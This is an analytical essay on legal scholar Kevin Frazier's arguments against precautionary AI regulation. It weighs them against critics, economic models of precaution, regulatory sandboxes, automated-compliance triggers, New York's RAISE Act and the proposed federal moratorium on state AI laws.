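# Kevin Frazier on AI policy: the case for innovation and against precautionary regulation

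## Frazier's argument against precautionary AI rules

Kevin Frazier is an American legal scholar who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law. He argues that lawmakers who regulate artificial intelligence before anyone has demonstrated a harm tend to do more damage than they prevent. He wants them to start from the results they hope to get from AI, such as better medicine, and remove the procedures that block those results. Critics who worry about AI safety respond that some harms would be too large or too permanent to wait for.

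Frazier has worked with organizations on both sides of that argument. On his CV, Frazier (2025) dates his affiliation with the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, to fall 2023 and lists himself as co-director of the Center for Law & AI Risk, an "effort to increase legal scholarship on AI risks". In its profile *Kevin Frazier*, LawAI credits him with the first open-source syllabus on law and AI and with help on draft legislation. He taught at St. Thomas University before Texas Law made him its first AI fellow. He is also a senior editor at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Texas Law's profile *Kevin Frazier* lists three appearances before Congress.

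Frazier's newer positions are with groups that favor lighter regulation. He is a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, appointed him an adjunct research fellow in February 2026. In Cato's announcement, he warned against "reactionary, heavy-handed regulations". He probably held this view before he took these positions. His publication list, *Kevin Frazier*, includes a San Francisco Chronicle op-ed titled "How overregulating AI could make the technology more dangerous" from October 2023, the same fall he joined the Institute for Law & AI.

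### Weak and strong precaution

Frazier opposes the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. It took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, when lawmakers wanted to act on dying forests and polluted seas before scientists had settled the causes. The principle now has more than twenty definitions. Under the best-known weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a serious or irreversible threat should not treat a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This wording lets governments weigh costs and leaves open who bears the burden of proof.

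The strong version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, drops the reference to cost and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Some activists go further and would forbid an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur.

At least one AI bill is strongly precautionary. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes a proposal in the Hawaii Legislature that "shifts the burden of proof" to innovators. The state measures that Frazier usually singles out are milder, calling for audits, reports or a new oversight body. He objects to them too, because he opposes precautionary regulation in the broad sense of rules that restrict a technology, or make its developer show that it is safe, before anyone has demonstrated harm.

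### The argument from procedure

The fullest statement of the case against precautionary AI rules is Frazier's *From Paralysis to Progress*, a 2025 essay for Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. He wrote it while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. The essay uses the Abundance framework, which the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson popularized in their book *Abundance*. Under this approach, policymakers decide what they want more of, then work backward to remove the procedures that stand in the way.

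Frazier first argues that zoning hearings draw nearby homeowners, who have the time to attend and a stake in property values, but not the people who would move in if the city allowed more building. He adds that agencies often lack the money and expertise to run the procedures that legislatures assign them. His example is California, which passed a groundbreaking privacy law and then struggled to get the agency responsible for it fully working.

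Frazier thinks a procedure can defeat its own purpose even when it works as designed. He writes that environmental impact statements under the National Environmental Policy Act take three years on average for certain projects, and that the money and experts that go into the report are then not available for building the housing or green infrastructure. Other projects never start, because a housing developer who faces a long and unpredictable approval process may build in another town.

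Frazier then applies the same argument to AI. New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, proposed audits. Colorado's AI Act imposed reporting duties, and Vermont had considered a new oversight body. Frazier grants that each might look prudent alone, but he argues that together they warrant a "strong presumption of procedure-induced paralysis". He uses "procedure-induced paralysis" to mean a state in which accumulated requirements stop useful AI projects from being built. He expects startups and public-interest developers to suffer most because they can least afford compliance staff. He expects some to give up or move, and others to sell to bigger companies.

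Most of Frazier's examples come from outside AI. *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish* (Frazier, 2025) borrows two from Klein and Thompson. The first is California's high-speed rail line, which the state planned to finish by 2020 for $33 billion. The cost has risen to $128 billion, partly because of environmental reviews, and Californians are still driving in the meantime. The second, Operation Warp Speed, succeeded. The Trump administration announced it in May 2020, gave drug companies new incentives, changed testing requirements and used pharmacy chains to deliver the shots. The first COVID-19 vaccines were ready seven months later.

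The AI cases are hypothetical. In the same essay, Frazier imagines a chip shortage in which Congress appropriates $750 billion for manufacturing but requires unanimous approval from a board drawn from five agencies, so only $50 billion has been paid out by 2031. In a guest essay for Newsday, Frazier imagines a St. Louis startup in 2028 with a model that spots pancreatic cancer six months earlier than the best radiologists. A state law drafted in 2025 requires a yearly bias audit by outside experts, but there are too few of them. The startup's funding runs out, the founders leave for Singapore and the model is never released.

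In *Why Academic Debates About AI Mislead Lawmakers—and the Public*, a September 2025 essay in the Fulcrum, Frazier puts much of the blame for such laws on professors. He argues that scholars debate whether AI could become conscious or deserve credit as a co-author, reporters pick up the debate, and it ends up in hearings. Legislators then either do nothing or pass something so broad that it does little, such as a law against using AI for acts that are already illegal, and workers worried about their jobs get no help. Frazier wants legal academics to study how particular industries use AI.

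Frazier's description of redundant state laws is plausible, but he gives less support for his claim that scholarly debates lead to them. The hearing that opens the essay is imaginary, and he traces no specific statute to a scholarly debate. Legislators have many other reasons to pass symbolic laws, and Frazier himself notes that such laws win headlines and votes.

### Whether housing and rail are good analogies

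The housing cases show that a review can do more harm than it prevents, and that the people it harms may never get a hearing. But people understand the harms of an apartment building fairly well, and those harms mostly affect one street. The same is roughly true of the cancer model. It does one task, its mistakes would hurt patients one at a time, and hospitals could stop using it.

It is much less true of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, if they could help someone make a biological weapon. Frazier's presumption covers both. He lists the RAISE Act, which is about catastrophic risk, next to Colorado's reporting rules.

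Whether a decision can be reversed affects how much caution is justified. Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, reviews the economic research on this in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), a paper on how precaution and innovation might fit together. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should develop a wilderness, given that it will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth. Waiting has a value of its own because it keeps both choices open, while building permanently rules out preservation. Later work extended the point to actions that raise future risk. It found that greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter early measures, though in some models this depends on assumptions about how people weigh risk.

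Frazier answers that laws are hard to reverse too. *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation*, a July 2025 National Law Review article that he co-wrote, warns that special interests defend existing laws and that early rules may lock in today's technology. That is a fair reason for caution about statutes, but a legislature can repeal a bad audit rule and cannot undo a pandemic.

Operation Warp Speed fits Frazier's argument poorly, because it kept a precautionary rule in place. Companies still had to run trials with tens of thousands of volunteers and obtain authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they could vaccinate the public. The government moved quickly by putting money and staff behind that process, which supports designing procedures around a goal more than it supports a presumption against procedures.

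Weak agency capacity doesn't necessarily justify fewer rules, since a legislature could also hire more people. Frazier accepts this in Newsday, where he tells lawmakers to fund talent before new mandates, or at least alongside them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) build a strategy on this idea, proposing that government avoid overregulating now while developing the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

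### Unseen harms and unseen benefits

Frazier tells lawmakers to "regulate like a scientist, not like a fortuneteller", though the essay that contains this advice opens with a prediction about 2028. He wants legislators to weigh forgone breakthroughs against speculative harms, but those breakthroughs are speculative too. He concedes in the Notice & Comment essay that the full loss from missed innovations will remain "unknown", and the evidence he offers there doesn't make lost benefits any easier to count than future harms.

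He does have better evidence elsewhere. The National Law Review article cites a study by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that when polymer suppliers suddenly faced a greater risk of lawsuits, innovation fell sharply further down the supply chain, in medical implants. Researchers can sometimes measure lost innovation by comparing the periods before and after a sudden legal change, but they can't make that comparison for a catastrophe that has never occurred. It would be worth running the same kind of study on state AI laws. Until someone does, the implant result shows that legal burdens can chill innovation, but not how much a given AI rule would.

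Other legal scholars start from the same uncertainty and reach the opposite conclusion. Arbel and co-authors (2024) weigh the costs, benefits and unknowns of AI and conclude that these justify precaution, with rules aimed at the technology itself rather than its uses. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle in international law to existential threats from AI.

The two camps differ largely over who should prevail when the evidence is inconclusive. Strong precaution favors the regulator, while Frazier's presumption favors the developer, because whoever proposes a rule must first show that it will not cause paralysis. Frazier does not explain why the burden of proof belongs there. His presumption is softer than a ban on regulating because evidence can override it, but he gives no test for when that should happen.

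Frazier's best reply is that he still wants rules. He rejects a "laissez-faire free-for-all" and wants regulators to set "clear, measurable outcomes" for safety, fairness, transparency and efficacy, then let developers decide how to meet them. One of the tools he favors is the sandbox, which relaxes rules for a limited time while a regulator watches a product.

For many products this is a good answer. A regulator can count missed tumors or compare a hiring tool's error rates across groups. It works less well for catastrophic risk, because the outcome is the disaster regulators want to prevent. They would have to measure something earlier, such as a model's performance in dangerous-capability tests, and requiring those tests would be a procedural rule. Frazier took up pre-release testing in 2026. Some procedures may also impose little burden. Herbosch (2026) criticizes both sweeping regulation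 and hands-off policy, and defends narrow safeguards such as good documentation and clear accountability.

### Does removing rules speed up innovation?

The presumption rests on the empirical claim that procedure slows innovation. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes this claim in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He is answering people who want to drop safety rules to win an AI race with China, not Frazier directly, but the evidence bears on both arguments.

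Abiri's strongest example is drug approval. After Congress began reforming the FDA's process in 1992, with fixed review deadlines and more resources, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, while approvals rose. He also cites Britain's financial sandbox, which cut the time to authorization by 40 percent compared with the regulator's usual process, and a meta-analysis of 58 studies finding that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation.

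These cases show that a well-run procedure works better than a badly run one. They are weaker evidence that a procedure works better than none, which is the comparison that would matter to Frazier's startups. Some of the evidence is also weaker than Abiri makes it sound. He presents a survey of investors about digital assets as early data on AI regulation. He also reports that China's security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE-Bot by roughly six months, which is the sort of delay Frazier complains of. And he concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. Frazier could accept most of that, but it is hard to reconcile with a strong presumption against AI procedures in general.

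### Reconciling precaution with innovation

Industry groups in Europe have promoted an "innovation principle", under which lawmakers must assess how a rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of this principle and the precautionary principle are compatible, since both compare finite losses, and that the two conflict only in their strong forms, which treat some losses as unacceptable whatever the benefit.

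The model comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a real signal from noise. A regulator has imperfect evidence about a technology and can make two mistakes: restrict something harmless or permit something harmful. To keep expected costs as low as possible, the regulator should restrict once the evidence passes this threshold:

threshold = (probability harmless ÷ probability harmful) × (added cost of wrongly restricting ÷ added cost of wrongly permitting)

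The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the technology were harmful than if it were harmless. In an invented example, the chance of harm is 1 percent and wrongly permitting the technology is as bad as wrongly restricting it. The threshold is then 99, so the regulator needs very strong evidence before stepping in. If wrongly permitting the technology were a thousand times worse than wrongly restricting it, the threshold would fall to about 0.1. The regulator should then restrict the technology even when the evidence is five times more likely if the technology is harmless.

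Under weak precaution, the threshold is so low that the regulator acts at once. The weak innovation principle is the reverse, and in between the regulator watches and waits. Kaivanto also argues that the calculation requires naming a specific intervention, because a reporting duty and a ban have very different costs. This is a problem for Frazier's presumption, which sets a high threshold for both a Colorado reporting duty and a frontier-model audit.

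Kaivanto admits that interest groups dispute every number that goes into the model. Kaivanto also concludes that regulators cannot identify all the costs the formula needs for general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list their uses and misuses in advance.

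## Public compute, research, sandboxes and adaptive rules

Regulators may lack the numbers they need to weigh a rule. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, proposed an international body to collect them for AI risks. He wrote the paper for Lawfare while he was still at St. Thomas. Unlike his complaint now, his objection then was that American lawmakers cared mostly about innovation and were doing too little to find out what could go wrong. A Senate working group had just recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation, but its advice on studying risks was much vaguer.

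### Research before regulation

Frazier models his approach to AI policy on car safety. Insurers and governments collect accident reports, engineers use them to design crash tests, and regulators update their standards when the tests expose a weakness. The next generation of cars then faces harder tests. He calls this the research-regulation cycle and wants AI policy to start with research, because lawmakers who skip that step tend to react to whichever accident made the news.

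He thinks governments have to pay for most of this work, since companies earn little from looking for risks. He also thinks no single country can do it well. The computing power costs too much, the experts live in many places, and a national laboratory would face pressure to help its own country win. (Meta helped fund the series in which the paper appeared, though Lawfare states that the company had no say over topics, authors or editing.)

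CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is one of two models the paper compares. It brings researchers and equipment together. Its members pay according to national income and have one vote each, and several of them closed their own physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to CERN. Frazier admires this arrangement but doubts that an international AI body could copy it. CERN's founding convention rules out military work, which was easy to accept for research on particle collisions. AI has obvious military and commercial uses, and the United States was already restricting China's access to advanced chips. CERN also began with a small group of neighboring countries, whereas an AI body would need many more members and perhaps the AI companies too.

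The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies on volunteer experts to review existing research and write reports on the state of climate science. It runs no laboratory. Its 195 member governments decide by consensus what the reports will cover. For one part of its fifth assessment, 659 experts reviewed the first draft, and 800 experts and 26 governments commented on the second. Frazier accepts that consensus can soften the findings, but he thinks governments that took part have less excuse to ignore them. He finds the IPCC model more feasible because it costs less and suits a field whose researchers already work all over the world.

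He acknowledges that an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years and that some contributors have called the work unsustainable. In 2017 the Trump administration withdrew $2 million, nearly half of the panel's annual operating expenses. An AI panel would have to report much faster, using experts who can earn far more elsewhere.

That delay is a serious problem when people are already using the models. Regulation is half of Frazier's cycle, and he doesn't claim that research can replace rules forever. But his own example suggests that some rules have to come first. Crash researchers have good data partly because regulators require companies to report crashes. AI researchers depend on what companies choose to share, and Frazier notes that OpenAI withheld information about GPT-4 when it released the model. A panel that only reviewed existing research would be limited to what the companies had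 disclosed. A basic disclosure rule would help the research he wants, so there seems little reason to delay it until the research is done.

The history of cars is also an odd argument for waiting to regulate. Frazier writes that for decades people discovered the dangers of cars mostly through bad luck, and he blames this on a rush to innovate.

### Four shortages

By April 2025 Frazier was writing more about AI's benefits than its risks. In the Abundance essay that imagines a chip shortage, Frazier says real shortages of compute, data, trained people and energy hold back researchers, nonprofits and startups.

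For compute, Frazier proposes a national AI infrastructure, which he compares to the interstate highways. Public data banks would give qualifying researchers and smaller developers training data. Universities, community colleges and vocational schools would teach computer science together with a field such as healthcare or energy, and would admit people in mid-career. He also wants special compute zones, where developers could get faster permits to build renewable power next to data centers. He credits that idea to Tim Fist and Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

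The essay doesn't include a budget, so the best guide to the cost is Frazier's earlier paper. In 2023, a federal task force published a plan for a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power and government data. The task force asked for an initial $2.6 billion and expected the resource to serve about 19,000 users. In 2024, Frazier thought this was too small and doubted Congress would keep funding it. He pointed to the superconducting super collider, a $5 billion physics machine that the House voted to stop funding in 1992.

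Frazier's earlier doubts don't rule out the 2025 proposal. They concerned risk research, which needs independence from a government that wants its own companies to win. A team building a tool for hospitals needs that independence less, but it still needs Congress to pay for new chips every few years. The later essay doesn't explain why Congress would be more reliable this time.

Fist sets out the energy proposal in far more detail in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*. Each zone would hold computing clusters that each need at least five gigawatts, as much power as several nuclear plants produce. The federal government would speed up environmental review, move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of the queue, and lend money for new kinds of power plant. In return, AI companies would have to protect their systems against hackers working for foreign governments.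 Fist argues that companies underinvest in security because spending on it puts them behind their competitors.

Frazier's summary leaves out the security half of this bargain. He also mentions only renewable power, while Fist expects natural gas to supply much of the power in the near term. The security omission is more interesting because the requirement is a precautionary rule in the broad sense. Developers would have to spend money before anyone had stolen a model. Fist put this requirement in a plan for building faster, which suggests that precaution and faster building can go together.

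Fist's figures partly support Frazier's argument about procedure. More than 70 percent of the energy projects waiting to connect to the American grid drop out because of long waits, which have doubled since 2005. But faster permits wouldn't fix equipment shortages. The world's largest maker of gas turbines has reportedly sold out beyond 2030, and transformers take one to two years to arrive.

### Measuring the benefits

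Frazier has also tried to answer the objection that AI's benefits are as speculative as its harms. The University of Texas School of Law's *AI Opportunity Inventory*, on which he works with researchers from Brown, Emory and elsewhere, collects examples of AI helping with public goals such as healthcare and disaster response. Researchers, governments, civil society groups and AI companies can submit cases, all of which go into a public database. A team from Brown, Berkeley and Texas then checks selected cases for impact, ethics and potential to grow, and moves those that pass into a second database.

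The organizers say they are looking for positive results, because people had struggled to find such cases outside company press releases. That is a fair reason to build the inventory. But a list of successes doesn't show how often similar projects fail, so it can't settle whether a given rule does more harm than good.

A later proposal would produce better evidence. In *Unlocking Public Value*, Frazier (2026) asks AI companies to give governments free use of their best models through "AI Opportunity Zones." A city or school district would compete for a grant by proposing to rebuild a whole public service around AI. The project would run for at least a year alongside a control group that kept the old system, and the government would publish the results even if the new system did worse.

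The control group is the best part of the plan, and most of Frazier's other examples lack one. The weak point is that AI companies would sit on the consortium that chooses the projects and keeps the archive of results. Frazier's pitch to those companies is that good results would improve their reputations and bring in customers. The trials would be more convincing if the companies supplied the models and had no other role. Governments might also come to depend on a service that they can't afford once the grant ends. Frazier would require portable data and open standards, which would make it easier to change supplier but wouldn't cover the cost of the service.

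Frazier (2026) took a similar approach to labor law in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, his January 14, 2026, testimony before the House Committee on Education and the Workforce. He expects AI to push more people into working for several clients and taking short-term jobs, and he thinks nobody can forecast which skills will matter. He therefore asked Congress to gather better data and then test policies for limited periods.

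Frazier's proposal on youth wages shows what he means by adaptive governance. Federal law lets employers pay young workers a lower minimum wage for their first 90 days. He would extend this to 180 days to give firms more reason to train beginners, but the extension would expire after two years. During that time, the Labor Department would check whether the trainees went on to earn more and whether employers had used them to replace adults. Congress would then have to review the results and decide whether to continue the extension.

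Frazier is more careful where a mistake could injure someone. He would let 17-year-old students train in hazardous occupations, but keep them away from the most dangerous tasks and require supervision, safety instruction and reports of serious incidents. Those protections would apply from the first day, and safety advocates want the same timing for protections on frontier models.

In the testimony, Frazier also accepts some reporting duties. He wants companies to tell the government how they use AI, and he argues against exempting small firms because Congress would then miss businesses that are often the first to try new things. He would limit the burden by automating the reports, giving firms a chance to correct mistakes and making the duty expire unless Congress renews it. These limits are sensible, but startups would still have to report, and he wants to protect them from Colorado's reporting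 duties. He seems to object more to expensive or unused reports than to reporting itself.

In *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Robert C. “Bobby” Scott*, the committee's senior Democrat wanted Congress to act "carefully and methodically" when bringing AI into schools and workplaces (Scott, 2026). A two-year trial with a published evaluation could satisfy both Scott and Frazier.

### Sandboxes

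In the same testimony, Frazier calls regulatory sandboxes "indispensable". He lists them with retrospective review and sunrise clauses, which delay a law until a set date or event. He says little about how a sandbox should work, such as which rules it would waive or what result would end the test, but other supporters have supplied the details.

The main federal proposal is the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. A company would apply to the White House science office for a two-year waiver from a federal rule. It would have to show that the benefits of its product outweigh the risks, and it would have to report incidents while the waiver was in effect. The company could renew the waiver up to four times, for a total of ten years, which would look more like an exemption than a test.

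The bill also puts the burden of proof on the developer, unlike Frazier's presumption against AI procedures. But a company takes on this burden voluntarily, in exchange for relief from an existing rule. A sandbox therefore offers little where no rule applies yet, as with many of the risks from frontier models.

The evidence for sandboxes is mixed. Hilary Allen, a law professor, reviewed ten years of them and found gains for the firms that took part but little evidence of wider benefit. Abiri cites faster authorizations in Britain, which got firms to market sooner but aren't evidence that customers were better off or that the regulator wrote better rules afterward. Even Ryan Nabil, who supports sandboxes, faults the design of Cruz's bill.

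Frazier could improve on the bill by borrowing from his own Opportunity Zones. If every waiver came with a comparison group and a duty to publish failures, a sandbox would at least produce the kind of evidence Allen found lacking.

### Waiting until compliance is cheap

Frazier developed his most promising idea with Cullen O'Keefe, the research director at LawAI, who generally favors more regulation of AI than Frazier does. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) say that they are on opposite sides of that debate, and they cite Frazier's essay "True Confessions of an AI Flip Flopper" for his side.

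They start from the premise that AI can do more and more of the work that AI rules require. It can run safety tests, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and write to regulators. As it improves, the cost of obeying a rule should fall. A legislature could therefore pass a rule now and have it take effect only when compliance has become cheap. They call this condition an automatability trigger, which is in effect a sunrise clause tied to the cost of compliance.

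O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, present delayed regulation as a trade. People who want regulation agree to wait, and people who oppose it commit to accepting it once AI has advanced further. A fixed starting date would work less well, because nobody knows how fast AI will improve.

Their sample law would fine anyone who exports certain models without authorization. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in compute to train and that either make a person without advanced training 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halve the cost of doing so. The law would take effect one month after the commerce secretary finds that an automated tool can identify such models. The tool could flag no more than 1 percent of harmless models, miss no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones, and cost no more than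 $10,000 per test. These numbers are placeholders for legislators to change.

An example with invented numbers shows how the price condition might work. Suppose human experts charge $320,000 to test one model, and an automated tool starts at the same price but halves in price every year. After five years it costs $10,000, and the law takes effect. A developer that tests four models a year then pays $40,000 instead of $1.28 million. But if the first model able to help someone make a pathogen appears after three years, the country goes two years without a rule it needs.

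O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the trigger could come too late. They answer that an AI system too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. This is plausible for a general-purpose model that can both plan an attack and complete compliance paperwork. It is less reassuring for a specialized biology model, which might be dangerous but useless for compliance. The price of compliance also depends on whether a company builds a compliance tool, although the prospect of the law would give companies a reason to build one.

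The accuracy condition may be harder to meet than the price. If 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a tool that misclassifies 1 percent of dangerous models and 1 percent of harmless ones would catch nearly all of the 10 but also flag about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so roughly half of its alarms would be false. People would have to check the alarms, which adds back some of the cost. Proving the miss rate is harder still. To be 95 percent confident that a tool misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, a regulator would have to test it on about 300 of them without a miss, and it is unlikely to have that many.

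There is also a political problem. O'Keefe and Frazier admit that nothing in their sample text forces the commerce secretary to make the finding, so an administration that dislikes regulation could put it off. The side that agreed to wait would then get nothing in return. They note that a legislature could add a provision to force the decision. One option is a backstop date, with the law taking effect when the tool is ready or after four years, whichever comes first.

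Some regulatory burdens would remain however good the AI tools became. AI can't guard a data center or shorten a mandatory six-month wait before developers release a model's weights. Some safety testing also depends on people trying to make a model misbehave. Easier paperwork also doesn't help when a rule keeps a product off the market. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, drove about a third of apps out of the Google Play store. This is better evidence of lost innovation than Frazier's hypothetical cancer startup, though it doesn't account for any privacy users gained.

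The two authors call their claim "fairly modest", but it adds to Frazier's case. The trigger gives his presumption against AI procedures the criterion it lacked, and it fits Kaivanto's formula, in which a cheaper rule needs less evidence of danger to justify it. But the trigger measures only a rule's cost, so it would delay a law that could prevent a pandemic until the required test cost $10,000, while letting a pointless law start at once if it was cheap to obey.

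## The dispute over New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025 Frazier argued in Lawfare against a New York bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The bill covered only the developers of the largest models, and most of its duties concerned harms on the scale of a mass-casualty attack. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who is also skeptical of most AI regulation, replied in Lawfare two weeks later.

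### The bill that passed

The legislature passed the bill on June 12. It applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required these companies to write and publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model. It also required them to adopt "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and prohibited them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk.

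Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The attorney general could seek a court order against a company that broke the law and a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Private citizens could not sue under the act.

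### Frazier's objections

In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, Frazier (2025) calls the bill's objectives "laudable" and writes that it and similar bills "rightfully aim to diminish the odds of catastrophic outcomes caused by AI". But he argues that New York chose the wrong tools and risked doing more harm than good.

He thinks the fines were the wrong size for nearly everyone. A rich lab could treat $10 million as a cost of doing business, while a smaller one might not survive it. He is half right. The figures were maximums that depended on how serious the violation was, so a court could fine a small lab less, but it could not fine a large one more. An earlier draft, which the New York State Senate printed in March, was better because it set the maximum at 5 percent of what the developer had spent on computing for its frontier models, rising to 15 percent for later violations.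 For a first violation, a lab that had spent $100 million would have faced a fine of at most $5 million, and a lab that had spent $4 billion would have faced up to $200 million. Legislators then replaced the percentages with flat caps, which made Frazier's objection stronger.

He also expects the attorney general to be short of staff and technical knowledge. Her office might then go after small labs with weak compliance teams instead of big ones with better lawyers. State judges often lack training in AI too, and Frazier worries that later courts would feel bound by a confused early ruling.

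Frazier's best argument is that the act's terms are vague. Researchers had proposed many safeguards against catastrophic misuse but had not agreed on which were adequate, so a developer could not know in advance what a court would find "reasonable" or "appropriate". He predicts that labs would respond by writing ever longer test reports, which might help them in court without making anyone safer.

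Frazier's objection about auditors was soon out of date. He writes that the bill would require a yearly audit by an independent third party, although few people were qualified to do one, and that labs might end up with a different auditor for each state. The March draft did require an audit, but legislators amended the bill on June 3, the day his essay appeared, and again on June 9, according to the bill history on Open States. The version that passed on June 12 has no audit requirement, as MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* confirms. Salib's reply still lists the audit as a requirement of the law.

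### Salib's reply

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, grants that Frazier's criticisms aren't exactly wrong. He objects that they would apply to any law, since every regulator has limited resources, every statute has some vague terms, and any given fine hurts a small company more than a large one.

That doesn't fully answer the objection about vagueness. Courts can decide whether a driver behaved reasonably because they have heard many such cases, but they had no comparable experience with frontier models. Salib's better argument is that an open-ended standard suits a field in which nobody yet knows the best precautions, because each company can choose its own. A detailed rule written in 2025 might have locked in the wrong precautions, as Frazier fears early regulation will do.

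Salib also thinks the drafters had already dealt with several of the objections. Very few startups have $100 million to spend on computing, and those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. The ban on private lawsuits removed one source of harassment, and the caps on fines were too low to ruin a company the law covered. Frazier replies that labs below the threshold would still spend money preparing to cross it. Some might, but a company planning to spend $100 million on computing is very unlike the St. Louis cancer startup in his Newsday essay.

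Salib also argued that the RAISE Act could not create a patchwork of state laws, because no state had a law on catastrophic AI risk in June 2025 and other states could copy New York's. If bad and conflicting laws did spread, Congress could override them then. He did not expect Congress to write a safety law of its own, because President Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI and Vice President Vance had told a summit in February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Rejecting the RAISE Act would therefore probably leave the country with no law on catastrophic AI risk.

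Salib groups Frazier with writers who agree that targeted rules on catastrophic risk are needed, which is more than Frazier says in the RAISE essay. In the essay, Frazier endorses the goal and says a good system would combine liability with technical standards, auditing and support for safety research, preferably at the federal level. He doesn't commit to a particular rule or explain what should happen if Congress does nothing.

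### The moratorium

Frazier proposed stopping the states from legislating in the meantime. He made the case in May 2025 in *1,000 AI Bills*, written with Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank. Frazier and Thierer (2025) counted a thousand AI bills in just over four months, the vast majority of them in the states. They wanted Congress either to set a national standard that overrode state rules or to declare a "learning period moratorium", during which companies could build while officials studied which problems needed new laws.

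They argue that a patchwork of state laws would add to the burden on startups. They quote Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who warned that such a patchwork would deter competition even as he signed his own state's AI law.

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into that year's budget bill, which the House passed on May 22. It would have barred states from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, stress that states could still have applied general laws, such as those on consumer protection and privacy, if those laws treated AI like any comparable technology. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, Gonzalez, Hester and other state legislators, writing with the AI critic Gary Marcus, claim that the moratorium would undo every state privacy law. They seem to have overlooked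 the exception for general laws.

The legislators have a stronger argument when they say that Frazier and Thierer present a false choice between a patchwork of state laws and a coherent federal law. No such federal law existed. Frazier and Thierer reply that existing law already covers many harms from AI, and that Congress also let the early internet grow under existing law. That is a reasonable answer for fraud or discrimination, but a much weaker one for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit comes too late for the victims and few companies could pay for $100 billion in damage.

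A ten-year learning period would also be long. Frazier and Thierer cite two earlier pauses as precedents, a 1998 ban on certain internet taxes and a 2004 limit on federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight limit runs until 2028. Both cases give little reason to think that a learning period ends once officials have learned enough.

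Morgan Lewis (2025) reported in *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* that the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill before the bill became law.

Gideon Lichfield (2025), a former editor-in-chief of WIRED, had proposed a compromise in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*. He points out that most state AI laws restrict how people use AI, not how companies develop it. New Hampshire and Alabama, for example, banned AI deepfakes in political campaigns, and Illinois barred employers from letting hiring tools infer an applicant's race from a zip code. He compares such laws to speed limits, and laws on developers to telling Ford what kinds of cars it can build. He would let the states pass as many laws on AI use as they like, since fifty experiments would show Congress what works.

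This doesn't help the RAISE Act, which Lichfield counts among the laws that burden developers. He would accept a narrower moratorium on those laws. His distinction makes sense, because a researcher can compare employers in Illinois with employers in Indiana, but a company usually releases the same frontier model in every state. If all fifty states passed laws on frontier models, companies might well follow the strictest one everywhere, leaving researchers no differences between states to compare.

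### How much the law would have to prevent

Neither Frazier nor Salib quantifies the bill's effects. Gonzalez and colleagues criticize Frazier and Thierer for not estimating the cost of regulation, but Gonzalez and colleagues also call that cost "relatively modest" without estimating it.

As an illustration that neither side gives, suppose the RAISE Act cost companies and the state $20 million a year in total. The law would break even when:

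cut in the yearly chance of a disaster × damage from the disaster = yearly cost of the law

The law would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by two percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 3 percent. A cut of 0.02 percentage points would be enough for a $100 billion disaster, which means preventing one such disaster every 5,000 years on average.

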